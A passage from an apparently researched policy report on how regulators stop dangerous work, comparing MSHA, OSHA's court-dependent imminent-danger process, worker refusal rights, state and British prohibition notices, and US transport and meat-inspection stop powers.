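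The dust standard also became stricter. Since 2011, MSHA has required at least 80 percent of the dust in every part of an underground coal mine to be incombustible. It also split the overworked district in two. In its *Corrective Action Plan*, MSHA reported that it had addressed all the internal review's recommendations by the end of 2013. This offers limited reassurance, because reviews of five earlier mine accidents had all found incomplete inspections, weak supervision and a failure to notice when operators departed from their plans, and the agency had taken corrective action each time.

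The company faced a record fine. MSHA issued 369 citations and orders over the disaster, 21 of them for flagrant violations, according to EHS Today's *MSHA Says Corporate Culture Led to Upper Big Branch Mine Explosion*. The penalties came to $10.8 million, Schmidt (2011) reported in *MSHA points to 'corporate culture' as UBB blast cause*. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, reached a $209 million settlement with federal prosecutors in December 2011. It agreed to pay for safety improvements and to drop its challenges to about 6,500 violations at former Massey mines, almost a tenth of the national backlog.

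Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive at the time of the explosion, went on trial in 2015. The jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of the more serious charges. A judge sentenced him to a year in prison in April 2016, according to a CNN report listed in US Deadly Events' *2010 — April 5, Gas Explosion, Upper Big Branch Coal Mine, Montcoal, WV*. He served the sentence and has since failed to get the conviction overturned, although prosecutors had not given his lawyers some documents.

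Congress did not change the Mine Act. A bill named after the late Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia would have given MSHA the power to subpoena documents and witnesses in its investigations, raised criminal penalties and strengthened protection for miners who report hazards. The House voted 214 to 193 for the bill in December 2010, but it failed because its sponsors had chosen a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority. Later versions also failed.

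MSHA fixed the pattern-of-violations process on its own in January 2013. Its new rule ended the formal warning stage and let the agency count violations that an operator was still contesting, so a mine could no longer avoid a notice by delaying or by improving for a few months. The rule did not ensure that MSHA would issue pattern notices, and they are still rare.

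## How OSHA gets dangerous work stopped

An MSHA specialist stopped the longwall at Upper Big Branch without waiting for a judge. The OSHA inspector who sees the cracked rock face on the highway job has to start by asking the foreman to stop work. If the foreman refuses, the inspector has to convince OSHA's managers, they have to convince the Labor Department's lawyers, and the lawyers have to convince a federal judge to order the work stopped. Most employers seem to stop when first asked, and the department rarely goes to court.

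### From the rock face to the area director

Suppose one of the contractor's workers calls OSHA about the crack. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* tells the area director, who runs the local office, to get an inspector there the same day if possible and by the next day at the latest. If nobody can leave right away, the area director phones the contractor and tries to get the workers moved.

That call also warns the contractor that an inspector is coming. The OSH Act makes it a crime to warn of an inspection without authorization, but OSHA allows the warning here because it may get people out sooner. At the Upper Big Branch mine, warnings helped the company hide hazards. The exception makes sense for a cracked hillside, which nobody can hide overnight, but less sense when the hazard is how people work, which they can change while the inspector is there.

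The contractor can also refuse to let the inspector in. When an inspector visited Barlow's, an Idaho business, in 1975, the owner asked for a warrant and the inspector had none. According to Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement*, the Secretary of Labor took three months to ask a court for an order, and the owner defied it. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that OSHA generally needs a warrant if the employer objects. The Labor Department would presumably move faster for a failing rock face, and an inspector can often see a highway cut from the road.

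Once on site, the inspector decides whether the crack meets section 13's definition of an imminent danger. A toxic substance can qualify even if the illness appears much later, as long as the exposure is severe enough to shorten life or substantially reduce someone's physical or mental capacity. In principle, then, section 13 covers some of the slow-developing diseases that closure powers usually miss.

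The inspector then tells the employer about the danger and asks the employer to inform the workers and move them. Section 13 requires the inspector to tell the workers too. The manual gives the employer the first chance to tell the crew, but it doesn't forbid the inspector from warning the excavator driver directly.

If the foreman agrees, he has to pull people back, start making the face safe, and give a believable assurance that nobody will return until it is safe. For some hazards, protective equipment is enough in the meantime if the employer makes people use it. The inspector checks these promises on site. OSHA then doesn't post a notice or go to court, but it still cites any violations. The inspector also tells the workers that they had been in imminent danger.

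OSHA can get dangerous work stopped quickly. In 1989, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, asked OSHA's inspectors and their supervisors how long, on average, workers had remained at risk after an inspector discovered an imminent danger. It published the answers in *Occupational Safety & Health* (November 1990).

| Average time at risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 71% |
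| 1 to 4 hours | 13% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 6% |
| More than 8 hours | 10% |

Each respondent gave one average from memory, so the table doesn't show that 71 percent of dangers ended within an hour. An inspector with nine quick cases and one that lasted days might report a short average or a long one. Even so, one respondent in ten reported that the usual delay was longer than a normal shift.

### When the foreman says no

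If the foreman refuses, the inspector must call the area director for permission to post a Notice of an Alleged Imminent Danger. The notice has no legal force over the contractor. According to the manual, OSHA has "no authority to order the closing of a worksite" or to order workers to leave.

The notice warns workers of the danger. The inspector tells them that they have the right to refuse work in the dangerous area and that the law protects them from retaliation. The inspector also tells the employer that a federal court can stop the work.

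Meanwhile the area director calls the regional administrator, and they decide whether to consult the regional solicitor, the Labor Department's lawyer for that part of the country. They then either arrange to go to court or tell the inspector to take the notice down. In 1990 the regional administrator also had to make sure a headquarters official knew before anyone asked for a restraining order. The Secretary of Labor has delegated responsibilities under the OSH Act to the assistant secretary in charge of OSHA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*.

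The inspector may be the only one of these people who has seen the crack, even if all of them are quick and conscientious. OSHA recognizes that someone could be hurt before a court acts. Under its manual, the inspector should in that situation confer with the area director about what to do, which the inspector has already done.

The published evidence on how long a court takes is poor. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1990), issued in August under the same main title as the other GAO report, covers ways to strengthen the OSH Act. An official in one of OSHA's ten regions told GAO that the agency could usually get an injunction within 24 hours. OSHA had no figures to support this, and it had obtained so few orders nationwide that one regional official can't have seen many.

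A judge can grant a temporary restraining order without notifying the contractor, but under section 13 such an order lasts no more than five days. If cutting back the slope takes two weeks, the department has to return to court within that time and argue for an injunction with the contractor's lawyers present. The five-day limit doesn't apply to a restraining order granted after the contractor has been notified, or to a mine inspector's order.

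The court's power also depends on OSHA's own case against the employer. Section 13 allows an injunction "pending the outcome of an enforcement proceeding," so the injunction is a temporary measure until that proceeding ends. If OSHA closes its case without a citation, the Secretary can no longer ask for an injunction.

### Hazards under contest

The ordinary process can take years. An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body similar to the Mine Review Commission. Contesting the violation usually suspends the duty to correct it until the case is over, so the highway contractor could contest a citation for a missing barrier and leave the barrier off in the meantime. A mine operator has to fix the problem even while contesting the citation.

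An employer that contests only the size of the fine still has to correct the hazard, but an OSHA official told GAO that employers usually contested the whole citation. The number of contested inspections roughly tripled between fiscal 1984 and 1989, to about 3,400 a year. Suspending the duty to correct the hazard during a contest presumably also gives employers something to bargain with, since a settlement may be OSHA's quickest way to get the hazard fixed.

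A fair argument for the rule is that without it, an employer might spend heavily on a new guard for a machine and then learn from OSHRC that the old one was legal. As a compromise, GAO suggested that the employer provide temporary protection during the dispute and face an extra penalty if it refused and then lost.

In principle, section 13 can deal with the worst of these cases. Its definition of imminent danger depends on how long ordinary enforcement would take, and a contest makes that much longer. The manual therefore lets an inspector post an imminent danger notice even after the employer has contested the citation. A hazard that seemed able to wait a month for correction may become an imminent danger if the contest will delay correction for three years.

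The best-known attempt to use section 13 involved Dayton Tire's factory in Oklahoma City. A worker died in an accident there, and OSHA accused the company of 107 willful violations of the agency's lockout rule, according to OSHRC. The rule requires employers to shut off and lock a machine's power before anyone services it, so that nobody can start it with a person inside. Robert Reich, then Secretary of Labor, delivered the citation himself, accompanied by reporters and photographers, according to *Dayton Tire achieves reassessment by DC Circuit of all willful allegations* by Jones Day, the company's law firm.

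Reich also sued for an injunction under section 13. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma issued a written opinion in the case, *Reich v. Dayton Tire*, on May 19, 1994.

The fight over the citation lasted almost eighteen years. An OSHRC judge reduced the number of willful violations to 37 and the penalty to $518,000. The commissioners then raised the penalty to $1.975 million. In March 2012 a federal appeals court threw out their order and told them to set a new penalty for violations that were serious but not willful. While Dayton Tire contested the violations, OSHA could not have forced it to correct them without a court order.

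Dayton Tire also had a cabinet secretary's attention, which most employers never get. Because its leaders were in control, the department could commit fully to one case, but it did so only after a worker had died and OSHA had prepared 107 charges. An inspector with closure power might have locked out one machine on the first day. The inspector would still have had to notice the problem, which the Upper Big Branch inspectors often failed to do.

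### When workers sue the Secretary

If the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to seek an injunction, the OSH Act lets a worker who may be hurt, or the workers' representative, ask a federal judge for a writ of mandamus. The writ orders an official to perform a duty, which here is to ask for the injunction. Even then, the work can continue until a judge grants the injunction.

Workers at the Maid-Rite meatpacking plant in Dunmore, Pennsylvania, tried this in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The company had given them masks and face shields, but they said it still made them stand shoulder to shoulder on the production line. The dates come from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's decision in *Jane Doe I v. Eugene Scalia* (2023).

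| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 19, 2020 | Workers send OSHA a complaint of imminent danger |
| May 21 | OSHA treats the complaint as "non-formal" and asks the company for a written response |
| May 27 to June 29 | The workers contact OSHA three more times and report no improvement |
| July 8 | OSHA tells the company that it will inspect the next day |
| July 9 | OSHA inspects and afterwards finds no imminent danger |
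| July 22 | The workers sue |
| March 30, 2021 | The district court dismisses the case |
| January 31, 2023 | The appeals court upholds the dismissal |

The inspection came 51 days after the complaint. OSHA's current manual allows one day for a report of imminent danger, but the agency had handled this complaint through letters, which is a slower process. OSHA also warned the company before the visit. It admitted that this was unusual but said it needed to protect its own staff from the virus. The workers argued that the warning gave Maid-Rite time to make the line look safer, which is plausible because a manager can space people farther apart just for an inspection.

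The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania dismissed the suit because no OSHA inspector had recommended going to court. Under the court's reading of the law, workers could sue only if an inspector had found an imminent danger and the Secretary had rejected the inspector's recommendation. Workers could not have sued if an inspector missed the danger or OSHA never sent one. The Labor Department had proposed this reading but abandoned it on appeal. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit called the decision to abandon it wise but did not rule on the point.

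The appeals court dismissed the case for a different reason. OSHA had closed its inspection without a citation while the suit was pending, so the Secretary could no longer seek an injunction, and a court couldn't order him to. The workers pointed out that the Act also allows "such further relief as may be appropriate," but the judges replied that this phrase applied only to the same emergency procedure, which was no longer available.

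This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it leaves workers with very little recourse. OSHA has only six months from a violation to issue a citation, so if it finds nothing to cite, workers have little time to sue. The agency can also end the suit by closing the inspection that the workers are complaining about. No court decided whether the Maid-Rite line was an imminent danger. In more than fifty years of the OSH Act, no federal appeals court had previously ruled on the timing question, which suggests that workers seldom use this remedy.

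### When workers refuse

Workers can also step away from danger themselves. A 1973 Labor Department regulation prohibits employers from punishing them for this in certain circumstances, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* in 1980.

The case came from a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. Conveyors carried parts above the floor, and a wire-mesh screen about twenty feet up caught any that fell. Maintenance workers sometimes stepped onto the screen to clear it. Several had fallen partway through, and the company had begun to install stronger mesh. On June 28, 1974, a maintenance worker fell through the old mesh and died.

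Two of his colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to their managers about the screen. On July 9 they asked the plant's safety director for the name and telephone number of someone at OSHA, and Deemer spoke to an OSHA official that day. The next night their foreman told them to work on a section of the old screen, and they refused. He sent them to the personnel office. The company made them clock out, so they lost about six hours' pay, and it put written reprimands in their files.

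The regulation protected them only if they met several conditions:

- They genuinely feared death or serious injury, and a reasonable person in their place would have agreed that the danger was real.
- They refused in good faith and had no reasonable alternative.
- The danger was too urgent for OSHA's normal enforcement to remove it in time.
- Where possible, they had first asked the employer to correct it.

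Deemer and Cornwell had a strong case because someone had just died doing the same job, and they had complained to the company and called OSHA. Most workers would have less evidence. An excavator driver who refuses to dig below a crack has to hope that a judge will later find the fear reasonable, even if no rock falls.

The Secretary's authority to create this protection was also disputed. In *Marshall v. Daniel Construction Company Inc* (1977), a federal appeals court struck down the regulation as beyond that authority. The OSH Act already set out a procedure for imminent dangers, in which workers notify the Secretary and an inspector investigates. Congress had also rejected the "strike with pay" clause and the closure clause in 1970, and Whirlpool argued that the regulation brought them back.

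The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously. The regulation doesn't require employers to pay workers for tasks they refuse to do, and it gives no power to government officials. Workers may avoid the danger, but they cannot order the employer to fix it or to move everyone else out. The Court had the better argument, since it would be strange for a law meant to prevent deaths to let employers punish workers for refusing to risk their lives. But the right does little for the rest of the crew. If the excavator driver walks away, the foreman can ask another driver, who may not know about the crack or may need the wages more.

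Workers who are punished also have to complain to OSHA, whose investigators decide whether to take the case to court. In the 1989 survey, 26 percent of inspectors said that workers who reported violations had little or no protection from reprisals, and only 16 percent thought they were well protected, according to GAO. Refusing an order is riskier than reporting a violation, so protection for refusals may well have been weaker.

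### Four orders in five years

OSHA officials told GAO that they had obtained four restraining orders between fiscal 1984 and 1988, which is the best available count. In fiscal 1988 alone, MSHA's inspectors used their imminent-danger power about 1,200 times. The OSHA count is old, and it leaves out requests that judges refused and cases that employers settled after lawyers got involved. Even if the true number of attempts was several times higher, OSHA very rarely went to court.

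From a survey of OSHA's inspectors, GAO estimated that they found it necessary to have workers removed about 2,130 times in fiscal 1988, give or take 976. About 818 inspectors averaged 72 inspections each that year, or roughly 59,000 in total. They reported an imminent danger in about one inspection in 28, while MSHA's inspectors issued an order in about one in 81. The comparison is rough, because OSHA's inspectors were answering a questionnaire and didn't have to defend each case before a commission.

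By the same estimate, employers corrected about 2,100 of the 2,130 dangers without a court order, which is the best evidence that persuasion works. An employer who refuses an inspector faces a citation and possibly a court case, and the workers may walk off. If a willful violation of an OSHA standard then causes a death, prosecutors can charge the employer with a crime, and it is hard to plead ignorance after a federal inspector's warning. Many employers presumably also don't want anyone to be killed. In most cases, then, an inspector's order might have stopped the danger only a few minutes sooner.

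But the remaining 30 or so cases in a single year are hard to reconcile with four court orders in five years. The sample is too small for the figure of 30 to be reliable, but there may have been cases in which the employer didn't cooperate and the department didn't get an order. Four respondents also reported that workers had been injured or killed while OSHA was trying to get a danger corrected. GAO had sampled about a third of the inspectors, so there were probably more such cases, though four answers are too few for a national estimate.

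OSHA probably seeks injunctions rarely partly because going to court is a burden. A crew can dig a trench, lay a pipe and fill the trench in before a lawyer has finished the petition. Several layers of managers also have to agree that the case is worth bringing. It is harder to prove that OSHA is reluctant to seek injunctions. Its handling of the Maid-Rite complaint looks reluctant, but the agency was dealing with a new disease and its inspector did not find an imminent danger.

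The survey also doesn't measure how many dangers returned after the inspector left or how many no inspector saw. A foreman can move an excavator while the inspector watches and move it back the next morning, and follow-up visits made up only 6 percent of OSHA's inspections in fiscal 1989. Inspectors said that 72 percent of the employers they had cited for serious, willful or repeat violations fully complied with their agreements to correct them, and they didn't know whether another 21 percent had complied. Those figures cover all serious hazards, and an employer is probably more careful about one that nearly killed someone.

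The evidence suggests that persuasion usually works while an inspector is present, but there is much less evidence about what happens after the inspector leaves. In the survey, 80 percent of inspectors agreed that they should be able to shut down an imminent danger without a court order, and 10 percent disagreed. People often favor more authority for themselves, so this doesn't settle whether inspectors should have that power. A quarter of the inspectors also said that OSHA had trained them poorly to recognize an imminent danger, which is a reason to improve the training before giving them the power.

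Congress later considered a reform bill, reviewed in GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1992), that would have kept the courts in charge of closures but let OSHA impose large fines on employers who refused to correct an imminent danger or remove their workers. It would also have let OSHA require employers to correct serious hazards while contesting a citation. The bill did not pass. A foreman who ignores an OSHA inspector's warning still violates no order unless a judge has issued one.

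## Inspectors who can stop ordinary workplaces: US states and Britain

California runs its own safety program with OSHA's approval, and its inspectors can ban people from a dangerous area or machine without asking a judge. If the highway cut were in California, a foreman who sent the excavator back under the crack could go to jail. Washington's safety agency can also impose such bans without a judge, and Oregon's inspectors can post one if a manager agrees. British inspectors have been stopping work in ordinary workplaces since the 1970s.

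In 1970 Daniels told the House that nobody had documented any abuse of inspectors' power to stop work, while his opponents feared arbitrary closures. Britain and the US states that give inspectors this power are a better test of that fear than mining, because their inspectors visit the same mix of workplaces as OSHA's.

### Three states' orders

The table draws on the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 6325*, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.17.130*, and the rules and manuals of the agencies that apply such laws, including Cal/OSHA's *Order Prohibiting Use* (1987) and Oregon OSHA's *Inspections*.

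| | California: order prohibiting use | Oregon: red warning notice | Washington: order of immediate restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent hazard to employees | A condition that would break a safety rule if employees were exposed to it | A suspected violation that creates a substantial probability of death or serious harm |
| Who approves it | The inspector issues it; a district manager initials it afterwards | The director, the administrator or someone they designate | The director or an authorized representative |
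| How long it lasts | Until the agency finds that the hazard is gone | Until the employer reports a fix and the agency confirms it | The statute sets no limit |
| How the employer can challenge it | A hearing within 24 hours of asking for one | The rule sets out no appeal | An application to the county's superior court within 10 working days |

Cal/OSHA, California's safety agency, defines an imminent hazard in almost the same words as the OSH Act, so California inspectors can act alone on the same degree of danger that federal inspectors can only report.

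The inspector still begins by warning the employer and the workers and urging the employer to remove the hazard. If the employer won't or can't do so at once, the inspector fills in the order and attaches a yellow tag to the machine or area, usually with sealed wire. At the highway cut, the inspector could close the ground below the crack but not the whole construction site, because the statute limits the ban to the immediate area of the hazard. Anyone who enters a tagged area before it is safe, or removes the tag without permission, faces a fine of up to $1,000, a year in the county jail, or both, under *CA Lab Code Section 6326*.

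The district manager, who runs the local office, reviews the order only after the inspector has attached the tag. If the employer asks for a hearing, the same manager, or someone the manager chooses, presides. The inspector or another eyewitness must testify, the employer can question them, and the manager announces a decision immediately afterwards. An employer might reasonably doubt that a manager who has just initialed an order will readily cancel it. But the hearing takes place within a day, while even Utah Power & Light's unusually fast mining case took a week to reach a judge.

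California also employs safety consultants, who advise employers and leave orders to inspectors. If a consultant finds an imminent hazard and the employer doesn't fix it, the district manager must send an inspector immediately, and the consultant stays until the inspector arrives. The inspector can then tag the hazard, but doesn't issue a citation unless the employer still fails to correct it or disobeys the order. Without this limit on citations, probably few employers would invite a consultant in.

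Washington passed its law in 1973, three years after Congress refused OSHA the same power. The agency can issue an order even if the danger isn't imminent, but it must believe that the employer has broken a rule or failed in the general duty to keep the workplace safe. If heavy rain had loosened the rock face, a Washington official, unlike a mine inspector, would also have to believe that the contractor had done something wrong, such as leaving people to work beneath it. The statute doesn't specify which staff can sign an order, so an inspector can sign one only if the director delegates that power.

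Courts get involved later in Washington State than under the OSH Act. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.17.170* lets a court issue an injunction "in addition to and after" the agency's own order. A 2021 amendment set out how employers could contest an order and allowed daily penalties, according to Vote Smart's *Establishes Procedures for an Employer to Contest an Order of Immediate Restraint*.

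Oregon is harder to classify. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Prohibiting use of equipment involved in violation; red warning notice* (2011) let the director, or a representative with the director's approval, prohibit the use of a machine or a workplace. Under the current rule, nobody may use anything that carries a red warning notice until the agency removes the notice, except to fix the problem, so the notice seems to be a binding order.

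In a field manual, however, Oregon OSHA (2016) told inspectors that the notice was a warning and that the agency had "no authority to order the closing of a worksite." If an employer refused to cooperate, the inspector needed a manager's permission to post the notice. If the danger continued, the agency could then go to court. The manual follows federal OSHA's, which contains the same sentence about closing worksites, so Oregon OSHA may have copied a limit that made sense only for an agency without Oregon's statute.

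The notice probably does bind employers, because an earlier version of the rule, Oregon OSHA's *Red Warning Notice*, set fines of $100 to $5,000 for using tagged equipment, and up to $126,749 for an employer who did so willfully. But an inspector who followed the 2016 manual would have acted much as in a state where inspectors have to go to court, first asking a manager, then posting a notice, and turning to a judge if the employer kept working.

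### Britain's prohibition notices

Britain gives its inspectors a wider power than any of these states. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), an inspector can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity if the inspector believes it involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The danger need not be imminent, the employer need not have broken a rule, and the work need not have started.

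In the House debate, Eshleman complained that the Daniels bill left closure to an inspector's judgment without an objective standard. The British Act goes further by making the inspector's opinion the legal basis for a notice. But the notice must identify what creates the risk and give reasons for any claim that the employer has broken the law.

A notice can take effect immediately or after a set period. At the highway cut, the inspector could forbid digging beneath the face at once. The contractor could start again once it had dealt with the crack, because section 22 doesn't require an inspector to come back and agree. In a mine or a California workplace, an official normally has to lift the ban. The British arrangement saves the contractor from waiting for a second visit, but it relies on the contractor to judge whether the rock is safe. A contractor that misjudges this and restarts too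 early commits a crime. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, reports in *News updates* (2025) that a construction firm was fined £165,000 after ignoring a prohibition notice over fire safety.

The employer has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, a specialist court that mostly hears disputes between workers and employers. Assessors can sit with the tribunal. The notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it at the employer's request. A mine operator can't ask for such a suspension. British inspectors also serve improvement notices, which set a deadline for correcting a breach. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice.

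Inspectors can use the power against more than physical hazards such as cracked rock and unguarded machines. In July 2026 HSE announced a prohibition notice against an occupational health provider, a company that employers hire to check workers for signs of work-related disease, and called the action a landmark. Closure orders in American mines rarely concern illnesses that develop slowly, so this use of the power may prove important, though one notice is too few to tell.

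### When the inspector turns out to be wrong

In April 2013 an HSE inspector visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea with three specialists. People reached the installation mainly by helicopter, and the stairs and walkways to the helicopter deck had corroded. The inspectors thought someone could fall through the gratings, so they served a prohibition notice.

Chevron appealed in May. In July it arranged for the metalwork to be removed and tested, and by the following March it had an expert's report. All the metal passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe to see how badly it had corroded.

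The tribunal would have kept the notice, with some changes, if it had considered only what the inspector knew or should have known in April 2013. But it also considered the test results, concluded from them that nobody had been at risk of serious injury, and cancelled the notice. Scottish appeal judges agreed that the tribunal could use the tests. The Court of Appeal in England had taken the opposite view in 2015, in a case about the company Rotary Yorkshire. Lord Justice Laws argued there that an inspector may have to act in an emergency, and can be right to do so even if it later emerges that there was no danger.

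The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Chevron in February 2018. Lady Black, who wrote the judgment, accepted that the inspector's opinion is enough to create a notice. But she reasoned that the employer appeals against the notice, not the opinion, so the tribunal should ask whether the risk existed when the inspector served it. The tribunal can use any relevant evidence, including evidence that nobody had at the time. An employer still can't win by showing that it has since repaired the stairs.

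Lady Black's best argument was practical. Once an immediate notice is in force, the inspector can't withdraw it, even if the employer proves that the metal was sound. Only an appeal can remove it. If the tribunal had to ignore the proof, the employer might have to make useless repairs or risk prosecution for restarting. The inspector's lawyers replied that inspectors wouldn't enforce a notice they knew to be mistaken, although it would stay on HSE's public register. Lady Black thought this left the employer with a damaged reputation and a threat of prosecution, however unlikely, over a danger that never existed.

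The lawyers also warned that later evidence would make appeals slower and more expensive. Lady Black expected employers to hurry, since the notice would be costing them money. That may be true in general, but in this case Chevron's report came almost a year after the notice, and the final ruling came nearly four years after that.

A mine operator in Chevron's position would probably have lost, because the Mine Review Commission judges an order by what the inspector could have known at the time. The British tribunal had said it would have upheld a version of the notice by that test. Neither system lets a company ignore the inspector while it waits for a ruling. In Britain, breaking a notice before a tribunal cancels it remains a crime.

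The British approach has the advantage that a tribunal can find there was no danger without finding that the inspector did anything wrong. Lady Black suggested that inspectors might feel freer to serve notices if they knew an appeal could correct their mistakes. That is plausible, but inspectors could become more reluctant if their managers counted cancelled notices against them.

### How often British inspectors stop work

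Prohibition notices became routine almost immediately. The figures for 1975 to 1985 come from a ministerial answer in Hansard (1987) and include notices from local authorities, which enforce the law in some workplaces. The recent figures are approximate, cover only HSE, and come from the law firm DAC Beachcroft and the *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025).

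| Year | Prohibition notices | Improvement notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2,450 | 5,149 |
| 1977 | 3,130 | 9,253 |
| 1979 | 3,674 | 13,517 |
| 1981 | 3,185 | 12,321 |
| 1983 | 3,805 | 12,268 |
| 1985 | 3,479 | 11,052 |
| 2023/24, HSE only | 1,800 | 5,200 |
| 2024/25, HSE only | 1,200 | 3,200 |

Inspectors served almost 36,000 prohibition notices in those first eleven years. The later totals are much lower, partly because they leave out local authorities, whose enforcement figures HSE collects separately, according to its *LA intervention, and enforcement and prosecution activity*.

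Construction accounts for many of the notices. In 2019/20 HSE issued 1,086 prohibition notices on construction sites and 944 notices of other kinds, according to the architectural technologists' institute CIAT (2020). Inspectors there stopped work more often than they set deadlines, perhaps because crews often finish a dangerous job before a deadline would arrive.

HSE carried out about 13,200 inspections in 2024/25, or about eleven for every prohibition notice. American mine inspectors carried out about 81 inspections for every imminent-danger order in 1988. The comparison is rough, because a single British inspection can lead to several notices and HSE doesn't choose workplaces at random. The main reason for the difference may be that British inspectors don't need to find an imminent danger. Still, British inspectors clearly don't reserve this power for rare emergencies.

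The one-year fall of a third in HSE's prohibition notices is harder to explain. More than half of the inspections in 2024/25 focused on work-related health, where inspectors presumably find fewer hazards that require work to stop immediately, but this would explain the fall only if that share had grown. Improvement notices fell even faster, so the cause probably wasn't a particular reluctance to stop work.

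### What the figures say about abuse

None of these figures suggests frequent misuse, but they are a poor way to detect it. HSE reports that 91 percent of the businesses and others responsible for safety thought the outcome of its visit was proportionate to the risk. If each prohibition notice came from a separate inspection, only about 9 percent of inspections led to one. Every business that had to stop work could therefore have been among the 9 percent that did not call the outcome proportionate.

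HSE's public register can't be used to answer the question either, because it omits some of the notices that inspectors serve. HSE waits about five weeks before publishing a notice, to allow for appeals, and never registers one that a tribunal cancels. MSHA's list of imminent-danger orders has the same gap. In August 2026 the Conservative MP Kevin Hollinrake asked how many notices had concerned work at height that endangered people other than employees. The minister, Sir Stephen Timms, gave no number and referred him to the register, according to UK Parliament's *Work at Height Regulations 2005* (2026).

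A count of successful appeals would help, but appeals from before and after the Chevron ruling in 2018 would have to be interpreted differently. Gunnyeon (2018) writes in *HSE appeals* that before the ruling, notices were hard to overturn even when a company could show that its work had been safe. A low number of reversals in those years would therefore be little evidence of how often inspectors were right. Since 2018, a reversal has been better evidence that there was no danger, though not that the inspector behaved badly.

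Employers also choose which notices to fight. The inspector's lawyers told the Supreme Court that companies very often appealed to keep a notice off the public register, since one can hurt their chances of winning contracts. A firm that doesn't bid for contracts may fix the problem and pay for the lost day, even if it thinks the inspector was wrong.

The figures allow a rough check on the fear that inspectors would be drawn into strikes. Inspectors served 3,674 prohibition notices in 1979 and 3,737 in 1984, when Britain lost an unusually large number of working days to strikes, but they served 3,805 in 1983, when there were far fewer strikes. National totals can't be used to tell whether a union pressed an inspector to close a particular workshop, but if that happened, it was too rare to produce a surge in closures.

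## Stop powers of field officials in other US safety agencies

In the United States, an official's power to stop dangerous work depends heavily on the industry, whereas British inspectors can stop it in almost any workplace. A US roadside inspector acting alone can take a truck out of service, but an inspector who has worked at a nuclear plant for years cannot order it to shut down.

### Trucks, locomotives and rail cars

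A roadside inspector must put an "out of service" sticker on any truck whose mechanical condition or load would probably cause an accident or a breakdown, according to *Inspection of motor vehicles and intermodal equipment in operation* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Nobody may drive the truck or remove the sticker until the repairs are finished. The inspector doesn't have to come back and check them, so the trucking company decides for itself when the danger has gone, as a British contractor does under a prohibition notice. The company has 15 days to certify that it has corrected the violations.

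What would "likely cause an accident" is open to dispute, so inspectors use a detailed list. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance's *North American Standard Out-of-Service Criteria* (2004), an early edition of that list from an association of enforcement agencies, covers drivers as well as vehicles. Under the alliance's long-standing brake rule, a truck has to stop if a fifth of its brakes are defective. Inspectors take roughly one in five of the trucks they examine out of service, far more often than mine inspectors issue imminent-danger orders. Wrongly stopping a truck delays its load, which usually costs much less than idling a quarry.

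Inspectors from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) have a similar power over trains. If an inspector finds a locomotive unsafe for any reason and sends the railroad a written "special notice," the railroad must take the locomotive out of service until it is fixed, according to the legal reference site FindLaw. Freight cars are harder to stop because the inspector must find both that the car violates the freight car standards and that it is unsafe for further service, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

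If the railroad appeals, FRA immediately sends a different inspector to look at the equipment, which stays out of service in the meantime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals* (2010) gave these appeals to FRA's regional administrators, and a July 2025 FRA rule moved them to the headquarters division that handles the type of equipment. This is a sensible way to review a physical defect because a second expert can examine a cracked wheel within days, while a ruling from the Mine Review Commission can take years.

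Inspectors have less power over track. If a stretch of track doesn't meet the standard for the speed of its trains, the inspector can issue a special notice that lowers the speed limit until the railroad repairs the track. But FRA's *Track and Structures Compliance Manual* (2026) says inspectors can't shut a line themselves or make workers leave, even if the danger is imminent.

The inspector's report can still lead to a stop. A track owner that knows its track doesn't meet the standards must fix it or halt trains over it, and once an inspector has reported the defect, the owner can't claim ignorance. But the stop depends on the owner, and if it doesn't act, the inspector can recommend a fine or impose the lower speed.

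### Meat inspectors

A slaughterhouse can't legally sell its meat without a federal mark of inspection, so the Agriculture Department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) can close it by declining to inspect.

Inspectors on the floor usually take smaller steps. They can hold back suspect meat, reject a piece of equipment, or slow or stop the line, as long as they immediately tell the plant what they are doing and why. The eCFR's *Rules of Practice* allow this for insanitary conditions, contaminated or mislabeled products, cruelty to animals, and conditions that prevent FSIS from determining whether the meat is contaminated. In that last case, a meat inspector can stop the line without the evidence of danger that a mine inspector needs. On a poultry line running at 140 birds a minute, a ten-minute stop delays 1,400 birds.

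For larger problems, FSIS can withhold the mark from everything a plant makes or suspend inspection altogether, normally through the district office. It can do either without warning if, for example, the plant has shipped contaminated meat or someone there has threatened an inspector. If a plant's food safety plan keeps failing, FSIS must first give the plant notice and three business days to respond. Only the head of FSIS can seek to withdraw inspection permanently, by filing a formal complaint.

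More senior officials in the agency decide on larger stops. A plant that objects to an inspector's action has 30 days to appeal, first to the inspector's immediate supervisor. The supervisor isn't independent, but can probably decide quickly enough to keep the meat from spoiling.

### Ships, offshore platforms and strip mines

In the Coast Guard, the commander responsible for the port decides whether to detain a ship, rather than the officers who inspect it. Those officers board the ship and report problems such as a broken fire pump or a crew that can't launch the lifeboat. The commander can then detain the ship until the problem is fixed. The owner can appeal to more senior Coast Guard officers.

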